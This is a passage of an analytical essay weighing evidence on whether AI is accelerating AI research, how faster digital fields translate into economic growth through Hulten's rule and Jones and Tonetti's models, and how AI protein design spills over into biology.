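
By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI has automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment.

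A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it often means AI that builds them by itself.

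Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs increasing research effort to keep the same pace. AI could then supply a large part of that effort without speeding up progress. But an interview is much weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and Google has published nothing since October that shows its rate of progress has changed.

Google and Anthropic may really differ in how much they leave to AI. Patel cites Anthropic's count that Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This can't be compared directly with Google's 88 percent, because Anthropic's figure describes research work and Google's describes changes to code.

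OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a more direct measure, the loss of its successive base models on company code they had not seen in training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Usually each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a slowdown would have been normal.

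The record of losses suggests that something important changed in pretraining, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. But a loss that falls seven times faster doesn't make models improve seven times faster at useful work, and code is only one kind of text. The losses alone also can't show how much of the change came from AI rather than from compute, data or human ideas.

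### Does AI research reward the same skills as mathematics?

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of the argument is that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does, because an AI company can use a training recipe that works even if nobody can explain why. According to Patel, AI developers have needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. They have mostly combined existing ideas and tried many things, and AI's successes in mathematics show that it can now do both.

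Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It relies on attention, a method that lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text. Researchers already knew about attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

This is easier to see in hindsight. At the time, attention was one promising idea among many, and researchers would have needed computing power to test the others too. The comparison with mathematics is also weakest when it comes to checking results. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to check it again on a larger computer, but researchers have to retest a gain found in a small model in a large one. AI can produce conjectures about training as easily as conjectures about numbers, but testing the ones about training takes far more computing power.

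Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, raised a different objection, that AI can only improve a score if someone has defined one. Wu thinks most of the work lies in turning vague aims into scores that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that AI research already has good scores, especially the loss on held-out text. Others could be how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Patel adds that improvements tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, but both turned out to work for many other tasks.

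Wu also doubts that AI can produce the data that training needs. Here Patel relies on the study with Han. Data explained more of the progress than model design did, but the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. They didn't need experts in law or medicine for that, so AI might be able to do it too. But the study looked at public pretraining datasets, so it is weaker evidence about later training, where a company may need a lawyer to decide what counts as a good contract.

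Another reader, Jim, uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel largely agrees about today's models, which are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, for example, can solve a Millennium problem but can't edit Patel's videos. Patel's forecast depends on AI becoming very good at one narrow job, AI research, and then using that skill to improve everything else. If so, Jim's experience is poor evidence against the forecast, but good evidence of how little of the economy AI can take over now.

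Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated these questions in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is far less confident. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. METR's figures don't resolve this disagreement, because a company can work twice as fast and still run short of compute, or of ideas it can test in parallel, before it reaches full automation.

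Davidson separates two questions that such forecasts often combine: how soon AI will be able to do all AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Davidson now expects full automation much sooner than before, but the new evidence for continued acceleration is only moderate. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

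### Work that is hard to check

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. There is reason to expect less progress on other tasks, because companies can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can check. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the index mainly measures progress where training works best. An AI company could therefore double its pace on the index without doubling its pace on work such as choosing a research direction.

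METR has started to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates its best-known measure, the time horizon, which rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. In the original version, the horizon doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

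The failure to design useful tests bears directly on Wu's objection, because the search for a better model can't start until someone decides what it should be better at. If AI can't yet make that decision, people still have to, however fast the experiments become. But this is only one kind of task, and models have improved quickly at others they used to fail.

The trend looks solid on tasks that a computer can check. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled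 people, a possibility that remains untested.

Better models also make progress slower to measure. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of the problems. Harder tests need longer tasks, and timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. If three people each spent 160 hours on such a task at $100 an hour, METR would pay $48,000 for one data point. It could instead estimate the time, as it already does for some tasks, but the measure would then depend more on judgement just as companies and governments come to rely on it.

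## How much faster digital fields add to economic growth

People who expect AI's gains to come first from digital fields may mean that these fields will produce more results, such as theorems, programs or chip layouts. They may instead mean that digital industries will raise their total factor productivity (TFP), the output per combined unit of labour and capital, faster than other industries. Or they may mean that digital industries will contribute more to the growth of the whole economy.

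AI has clearly produced more results in mathematics and software, but these don't automatically add to economic growth. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did a few years ago. That makes the company more productive only if its customers get a better product, or if it needs fewer people and chips to make the same one. The effect on the economy also depends on how much people spend on such products.

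### Multiplying productivity growth by an industry's weight

The usual way to get from one industry to the whole economy is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

contribution to national growth = industry's weight × industry's productivity growth

If an industry has a weight of 2 percent and its productivity growth rises by 10 percentage points a year, it adds 0.2 points to national growth. A one-point rise in an industry with a weight of 20 percent adds the same amount. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example of a loss, in which a technology that accounts for 20 percent of spending becomes 10 percent less productive and total output falls by 2 percent.

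The weight is the industry's total sales divided by GDP. Those sales include sales to other companies, so the weights of all industries add up to more than 100 percent. Some economists measure an industry's productivity by value added, which leaves out what it buys from other industries. They use the industry's share of GDP as the weight instead.

The theorem describes small changes. In a competitive market, the price of a product reflects what a little more of it is worth to buyers. If software becomes ten times as plentiful, the last program someone installs is worth much less than the first, so today's price is a poor guide to the value of the increase.

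### Infinite software

In his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who modelled research budgets) takes this to an extreme by asking what would happen if we had infinite software today. He answers that we would be just 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of US GDP.

The calculation comes from a production function in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which Charles Jones wrote with Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford. With only two inputs, it looks like this:

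Y = [ s · A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) · B^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is GDP, A is the amount of software and B is the amount of everything else. If we choose units so that all three equal 1 today, s is software's share of GDP, 0.02. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else. At σ = 1/2, the equation becomes

Y = 1 / (0.02/A + 0.98/B)

This is a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law. When A becomes infinite and B stays at 1, the software term disappears and Y rises to 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The table compares this equation with Hulten's rule, applied as if it held for changes of any size.

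| Change in the amount of software | Change in GDP by Hulten's rule | Change in GDP with σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| 2 times as much | +2% | +1.0% |
| 10 times as much | +18% | +1.8% |
| Infinite | No limit | +2.0% |
| One tenth as much | −1.8% | −15% |

The two methods agree on the small change but diverge quickly as the changes get larger. Doubling the amount of software gives about half of the maximum possible gain. The last row shows that losing most of our software would do far more damage than its 2 percent share suggests, because banks, hospitals and factories all need some of it. Charles Jones similarly warns that the benefits of AI may arrive slowly while the harms come quickly.

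For any σ below one, infinite amounts of an input with share s multiply GDP by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The result depends heavily on σ, especially when s is large. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third.

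| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, which implies a gain from infinite software closer to 1 percent than to 2. They rely on estimates of how easily companies replace workers with machines, and most of these estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model the estimates are upper limits on σ, because companies can also respond by automating more tasks.

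The 2 percent share is rough because it covers the publishing industry, which includes newspapers and leaves out programmers who work for banks or car makers. But even if the true share were 6 percent, infinite software would add only about 6 percent to GDP at σ = 1/2.

A more important simplification is that everyone who now makes software stays idle once software is infinite. If they moved to other work and were equally good at it, the gain at σ = 1/2 would double to about 4 percent, for the same reason that moving money raised the ceilings in Benjamin Jones's model of research. For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, the gain would rise from 19 percent to about 78 percent if all the displaced workers became equally productive electricians, nurses and builders. Retraining would take years, and many would never manage it, so the actual gain is probably somewhere in between.

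The software example also covers only the work that software does now. A program that takes over an accountant's job adds to the tasks that machines can do, so its effect belongs in the right-hand column of the table. The example therefore gives good reason not to expect much from cheaper versions of existing programs, but only weak reason not to expect much from AI in general.

### Why a fast industry loses weight

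Benjamin Jones uses the term "double bottleneck" for the combination of slow tasks within research fields and slow industries within the economy. To make the whole economy grow ten times as fast, AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of all research, however fast digital research became.

The second bottleneck takes time to appear. Suppose digital industries make up 10 percent of the economy, and AI raises their productivity growth from 2 to 20 percent a year while productivity everywhere else grows by 1 percent. By Hulten's rule, they add 2 points to national growth in the first year, up from 0.2. But their products become about 16 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, people buy more of them, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so the digital share of spending falls to 4.5 percent after ten years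 and the contribution to growth falls to 0.9 points. After twenty years the share is 1.9 percent and the contribution 0.4 points, even though digital productivity is still growing by 20 percent a year.

Computers show a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution is below one.

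The rise in the 1990s also shows that when companies find enough new uses for a cheap input, its share of income can grow for years before falling prices reduce it. AI may be in such a phase now, but figures from a 2024 release can't show whether it is.

### Where research money goes and where productivity grows

US businesses performed $722 billion of research and development (R&D) in 2023, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a report from the government statistics agency NCSES. Manufacturers did 55 percent of it. SSTI's *Useful Stats* puts the 2024 total at $765 billion.

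Much of this money goes to companies with digital research, but the statistics don't separate digital projects from physical ones. A car maker's R&D includes software for its cars, and a chip company's includes trials in a factory. FABBS's *New Report Reviews Changing R&D Landscape* (2025) lists five industries that accounted for 80 percent of business R&D funding in 2022: information, chemicals (including drugs), computers and electronics, professional and technical services, and transport equipment. At least two of the five depend on laboratories or test tracks for much of their work.

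Software publishers spend 14.6 percent of their sales on R&D, compared with 5.1 percent for all companies in the NCSES survey. Semiconductor companies spend 25.8 percent and drug makers 17.8 percent. Digital research needs equipment too. In 2023 the information industry spent $7.8 billion on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets for R&D, almost as much as the $8.2 billion that drug makers spent.

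Spending on research is a poor guide to productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate TFP growth for several parts of the US economy. The last column gives their estimate of how much of that growth would have disappeared if machines had taken over no new tasks after the first year.

| Part of the economy | Years | TFP growth per year | Growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|
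| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | At least 20% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | At least 28% |
| Software and other publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | At least 50% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | At least 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | At least 50% |
| All private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | At least 87% |

If computer makers had a weight of 2 percent, growth of 12.8 percent would contribute 0.26 points a year. That would be almost a third of the growth in US TFP as a whole, which was about 0.8 percent a year over a similar period, 1988 to 2022, according to government estimates in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. A software industry with the same weight would contribute 0.04 points.

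The computer industry is therefore the best precedent for a small industry whose fast productivity growth matters to the whole economy. But computers are made in factories, so the industry isn't fully digital. Software's research pipeline is digital from writing the code to testing it, yet its productivity grew hardly faster than that of shops and car makers. Part of the gap between computers and software may come from measurement, because statisticians can count a chip's calculations per second but can't easily measure how much a word processor has improved. Even so, the record offers little evidence that a digital pipeline by itself brings fast productivity growth.

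### Two simulations of the next fifty years

The large losses in the last column of the table are central to Jones and Tonetti's forecast. In their model, the economy consists of a fixed set of tasks, and companies switch a task from a person to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply. The switch gains nothing at first, because the two cost the same at that moment, but gains follow as the machine keeps improving faster than a person does. In private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

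If machines had improved only at a fixed list of tasks, growth would have run into the same limit as it would with infinite software. Most growth came from using improving machines for more and more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate, for each decade, how far companies had automated them. By this method, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The two economists call the measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

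The forecast adds research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one run of the model, machines improve as they have in private business as a whole. In a second run, they improve as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy automates like the computer industry |
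|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth in the model speeds up without limit once machines do everything, though no real economy can produce an infinite income. This takes longer than many readers expected. Even when every machine improves as fast as computers have, the last tasks that people do hold the economy back for decades.

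Jones and Tonetti calculate how strongly growth feeds on itself in each run, on a scale where anything above 1 leads to explosive growth. The computer run scores 2.06 and the slow run 0.95. Growth in the slow run would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but so gradually that nobody alive today would see much of the increase. For the next 75 years, the slow run is almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need a person.

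These results are preliminary. The abstract of the February version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent instead of 13. In Charles Jones's talk in May, growth in the fast run reached 13 percent in 2040 instead of nearly 10. The difference between the two runs is much larger than either revision.

The fast run should also be easy to recognise, because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the average of the last 150 years. If the US economy doesn't reach that rate within the next few years, it isn't on that path, or at least not yet.

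### How soon will machines do the remaining work?

Private businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, automating half of the tasks people still do takes about 41 years, compared with about 17 years at the computer industry's pace of roughly 4 percent a year.

A post on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that even the faster pace is much too slow, and predicts economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. According to the post, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect. The post also predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around the end of this decade. Once no essential task needs a person, human labour no longer limits growth, so the elasticity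 that slows growth in the model hardly matters. Shortages of other inputs, such as energy, would limit growth instead.

The objection about the data is fair, because a trend that ends in 2023 doesn't reflect what AI agents have done since. But the post's main evidence for a faster pace is METR's time horizon, which covers work on computers, and extending it to physical work is a guess.

This forecast depends more on the guess about robots than on the speed of digital fields. Suppose AI took over all cognitive work within ten years and became infinitely good at it. With σ = 0.3, output would rise 19 percent, which would add a little under 2 points a year to growth over the decade. If all the displaced workers found equally productive physical work, growth would instead rise by about 6 points a year. Growth of 30 percent a year requires machines that can also do physical work, such as building,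 carrying and repairing things.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the structure of the model. In the model, research produces one general stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in the same proportions, but companies have a strong reason to aim research at whatever task is holding them back. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish AI research from any other kind. And it treats human labour as scarce, although companies may soon be able to add digital workers by investing in them.

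The first of these objections seems the strongest. If nurses become the scarcest input in the economy, anyone who invents a machine that does part of their work will get rich, so research should move towards such tasks. This would speed up growth in the model, but only as far as those tasks can be automated. Companies have long wanted self-driving cars, for example, and Charles Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since the robot car race of 2005. Digital workers change less than they seem to, because the model can already count them as machines. The open question is again how many tasks they can take over each year. The essay concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", but it doesn't offer one.

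Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, find that better forecasts of AI progress probably wouldn't settle the matter. The experts they surveyed disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do for the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

### Research or ordinary work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in their Epoch AI essay that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and that faster research will matter less at every stage. They start with how much research has contributed to growth so far. US total factor productivity grew 0.8 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and private R&D accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of that. They estimate that public R&D added about as much. Output per hour grew 1.9 percent a year over the same period, so private and public R&D together explain about a fifth of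 that growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

They estimate that 10 percent more labour raises output by about 6 percent, compared with only a little over 1 percent for 10 percent more R&D. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Companies usually capture only part of the benefit of their inventions, which is another reason ordinary work is the more profitable use of AI.

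Erdil and Barnett's third argument is that by the time AI can do all the tasks of a medical scientist, it will also be able to do most other jobs. They went through 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others require handling samples, operating instruments or coordinating people over a long project.

The timing argument is much weaker for digital fields, which don't involve physical work such as preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett are right about research as a whole, but research that needs only a computer can advance well ahead of ordinary work, as it already has in mathematics.

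The estimate of one fifth is probably too low as well. Companies buy more equipment partly because research has made better equipment available, and managers can spread good methods only after somebody has worked them out. Erdil and Barnett consider the opposite extreme, in which R&D causes all TFP growth. On that assumption, 10 percent more research spending raises output by about 3 percent, still only half the effect of 10 percent more labour.

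In his talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones said that research is arguably the most important way AI will affect the economy, since it can change the rate of growth. An AI that does the work of a thousand clerks raises output once, while an AI that speeds up research can add something new each year. Erdil and Barnett reply in effect that a much larger economy would also invest more and learn more, which raises growth too. The two positions differ more about the next few years, when automating ordinary work offers the larger and more certain gain, than about the coming decades.

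Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what faster digital research could add to growth. The 45 percent of business R&D done outside manufacturing can stand in for digital research, though it includes some laboratory work and leaves out chip design. If all R&D dollars are equally productive, this research now contributes 0.09 percentage points a year to TFP growth. If AI doubled its pace everywhere, as it may have done at Anthropic, TFP growth would rise from 0.8 to about 0.9 percent a year. If AI multiplied the pace by ten, TFP growth would double to about 1.6 percent.

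An extra 0.8 percentage points of annual growth would be a very large gain if it lasted. In an example from Benjamin Jones, raising growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make people about 50 times as rich as today after 150 years, instead of about 15 times. But a burst of faster digital research would probably not keep up its full contribution for nearly that long, because the share of spending that goes to digital products would shrink as they got cheaper, and new ideas would get harder to find.

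### What GDP leaves out

GDP values products at the prices people pay for them, so it can miss much of what digital fields produce. Suppose a million people each pay $50 a year for a photo program, then AI helps volunteers write an equally good free one and everyone switches. Spending on photo software falls by $50 million a year, but people can still edit their photos, and each has $50 to spend on something else. GDP includes whatever they buy with that money, but not the value of the free program.

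National accounts generally value unsold research, including most proofs, at what it cost to produce. If a mathematician earning $100,000 a year takes a year to settle a conjecture, the result counts for about $100,000. The Erdős conjecture that GPT-6 Astra settled for $218 counts for about $218, although the theorem would be worth just as much to other mathematicians however much it cost to prove. If AI finds ten times as many theorems at a hundredth of the cost each, the recorded value of the work falls by nine tenths. Statisticians could correct for this if they knew how much mathematics a dollar buys, but nobody has a good unit for measuring mathematics.

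GDP can also rise when people are no better off, for example when companies pay consultants to replace their outdated 1024-bit RSA keys.

Health may be the largest benefit that GDP omits. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that AI-based research could give the average person several more decades of healthy life, and that this could matter more than economic growth. GDP would include the price of the drugs but not the value of the extra years. When a drug's patent expired and its price fell, it would add even less to GDP, even though patients would live just as long.

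## Whether gains in digital fields speed up physical ones

Extending healthy life requires treatments that work in patients, and researchers can't show that a treatment works using computers alone. Faster digital research helps only if some of the gain carries over into medicine, an effect economists call a spillover. Spillovers can include better software and AI models, simulations that replace laboratory tests or help researchers choose better ones, and cheaper computing power.

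### Software and models as tools

A laboratory can benefit from AI research without doing any. When a company releases a new model, a biologist can use it the same day to plan experiments, analyse data or program a robot. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI workload to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, work that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten. Mouse studies, incubation and clinical trials would still cost about as much and take as long as they do now.

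A digital tool can still change what laboratories work on. AlphaFold2, a version of DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, gave biologists predicted structures for many proteins whose structures were unknown. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that Hill and Stein found basic research on those proteins then increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. The comparison helps rule out a general boom in protein research as the explanation, but it measures research activity rather than new drugs.

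Bazzichi and colleagues also cite a study of natural scientists in which those who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5 percent. Some of the difference in paper counts is probably because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. In drug research, AI helps most in companies whose experts can recognise its false positives, since it may take months of tests to find out that a promising molecule doesn't work.

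Better tools could even make companies more cautious. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, an invention earns a monopoly profit until a rival's better product replaces it. AI makes ambitious inventions easier, but it also helps rivals replace them sooner. Suppose a new material would earn $10 million a year for ten years, enough to justify a $70 million development programme. If rivals replace it after five years, it earns only $50 million, and the company would do better with a cheap improvement to an old material. In the model, this can happen once AI does a large enough share of the research. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that faster invention could discourage investment in expensive physical tests.

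### Proteins designed on a computer

In November 2026 OpenAI published results on how many computer-made protein designs passed a physical test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models design proteins with reasoning and code, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, details the experiment. GPT-6.2 had to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it.

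GPT-6.2 proposed a three-dimensional shape for each minibinder. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then chose a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape. Two other specialised models, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, removed candidates that seemed unlikely to work. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the remaining designs and tested whether they attached to their targets. Thirty-five did, or 10.9 percent. All five targets had at least one binder, but 18 of the 35 attached to IL-17A, an immune signalling protein, and only one attached to TrkA.

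General-purpose models therefore made the shapes, but not the whole design. GPT-6 could not have replaced the specialised filters either. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 at predicting a complete structure from its sequence, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the specialised design program RFdiffusion achieved a hit rate of 19 percent in its original paper, though the comparison is rough because hit rates depend heavily on the targets. Still, GPT-6 is a clear example of a spillover, because OpenAI built it for general use and biologists got a fairly good protein designer.

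Anthropic ran a similar campaign in August 2026. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude chose for itself which specialised design and folding models to install and run. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins, and 354 of the 1,320 designs (27 percent) attached to their targets. Claude found proteins that attached to 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. A sixteenth target clumped, so nobody could tell whether its designs worked.

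### What the digital stage saved

A protein of 60 amino acids has about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences, so no laboratory could try them all. Design programs reduce the search to a few hundred candidates, and a useful share of those work. Older methods also narrow the search, for instance by letting an animal's immune system produce antibodies, so not all of this reduction is a gain from AI.

The table shows how many designs a laboratory must test to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one binder, if every design has the same chance of success.

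| Hit rate | Designs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 300 |
| 10.9 percent (OpenAI) | About 26 |
| 19 percent (RFdiffusion) | About 14 |
| 27 percent (Anthropic) | About 10 |

A common laboratory plate has 96 wells. With one design per well, a laboratory needs four plates to be fairly sure of finding a binder at a 1 percent hit rate, but only one plate at 11 or 27 percent. Raising the hit rate from 11 to 27 percent saves some material but hardly any time, because the laboratory tests all the designs on a plate together. A higher hit rate helps more with difficult targets. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, the hit rate for TrkA was about one in 64, and a laboratory would need about 190 designs to be fairly sure of a binder.

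As in OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiment, the larger saving in time would come from needing fewer rounds.

### From a binder to a medicine

Binding to a target is an early step in developing a drug. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no measurements of how tightly the proteins bind, how strongly they act or whether they are toxic. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety are still to come.

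A protein that binds well to IL-17A could still fail as a drug. It might attach at a spot that leaves IL-17A's signal unaffected, attach to healthy proteins elsewhere, fall apart in the blood within minutes or provoke an immune reaction. If it avoids these problems, a company must learn to produce it in quantity and then run trials in patients, which take years.

Simulation could help much more by predicting which drugs will fail in trials than by speeding up the search for a binder. Suppose trials take six years and one drug in ten passes them. Cutting the search for a binder from six months to three would bring each drug out three months earlier. If a simulation could identify enough of the failures in advance that one drug in five passed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each trial would still take six years. Developers would need data from many past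 trials to build such a simulation, and new data would arrive only as fast as patients go through new trials.

### When a simulation can replace a test

The protein campaigns of OpenAI and Anthropic used simulation to choose which designs to make, but laboratories still measured the binding. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about an earlier protein project, calls computer-only evaluations of protein models "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean the proteins are more useful.

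When AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres in 2025, an accurate simulator replaced trials on live machines. Google could replay detailed records of real jobs, and its engineers had written the rules that the machines follow. But nobody has such a complete record of what happens to a protein in the human body.

In an older case from biology, simulation came closer to replacing physical experiments. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how researchers used Geneformer, a model of gene activity, to simulate deleting genes and find possible drug targets for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The simulation replaced many deletions that a laboratory would otherwise have had to carry out. The researchers still had to test the best candidates physically, and those experiments supported the targets.

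A company can safely skip a test when past simulations and measurements have agreed under similar conditions. Simulations can therefore replace tests most easily for small changes to familiar products. Tests are hardest to skip for something like a new kind of drug, where results are least predictable and there are few measurements to check a simulation against.

### Cheaper computing power

Better chips make simulations cheaper in every field, but the benefit depends on how the amount of computing grows with the size of the problem. In a common method for simulating the electrons in a material, doubling the number of atoms requires about eight times as much computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year over the long run. A laboratory with a fixed budget would therefore wait about five years to double the number of atoms it can simulate.

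According to Genewein and colleagues, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of AI algorithms about threefold. Combined with a 1.5-fold yearly gain from better chips, this multiplies AI companies' effective computing power by about ten each year. A materials laboratory using the same chips gets only the 1.5-fold gain unless its budget grows or someone improves its algorithms.

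AI can help design the next generation of chips, but these still take months to manufacture, and building a new factory takes years. The finished chips speed up both simulations and AI research, so AI research can benefit from the advances in chipmaking it helped produce.

### Research fields that help one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one sector of the economy speeds up progress in others. In the model, AI does some share of the tasks in each sector. Better software and chips increase the amount of AI labour, which speeds up research on software, chips and everything else. AI labour also raises the output of goods and services, and some of the extra output pays for more research and more chips.

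Diminishing returns work against both feedback effects, because each improvement takes more research than the last. Growth becomes explosive, accelerating without limit, if the two effects together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

A simplified version with two sectors, AI software and chip technology, shows how this works. It keeps spending on chips and the number of human researchers constant, and leaves out the feedback from higher output. The amount of AI labour then depends only on two things:

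AI labour ∝ software efficiency × computing power per dollar

For each sector, let f be the share of research tasks that AI does. Let r be the number of times the technology doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If r is 0.8, for example, doubling that effort makes the technology 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as good. Growth accelerates without limit if

f(software) · r(software) + f(chips) · r(chips) > 1

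Suppose AI does all software research, where r is 0.8, and 10 percent of chip research, where r is 4. Multiplying each r by AI's share of the research and adding the results gives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. If AI labour grows by 10 percent a year, software improves by about 8 percent a year and chips by 4 percent, which raises the growth of AI labour to about 12 percent. The same steps then raise it to about 14 percent, and so on.

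With software alone, 10 percent growth in AI labour would lead to 8 percent growth, then 6.4 percent, and progress would fade. With chips alone, it would fade even faster. With both sectors together, growth would speed up. If AI did 5 percent of chip research instead of 10, the two sectors' feedback effects would sum to exactly one and growth would stay constant.

Medicine does not appear in this sum because a better heart drug doesn't improve chips or software. Medicine can benefit from AI research but contributes very little in return, apart from the money that a richer and healthier population can spend on research.

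### What the full model predicts

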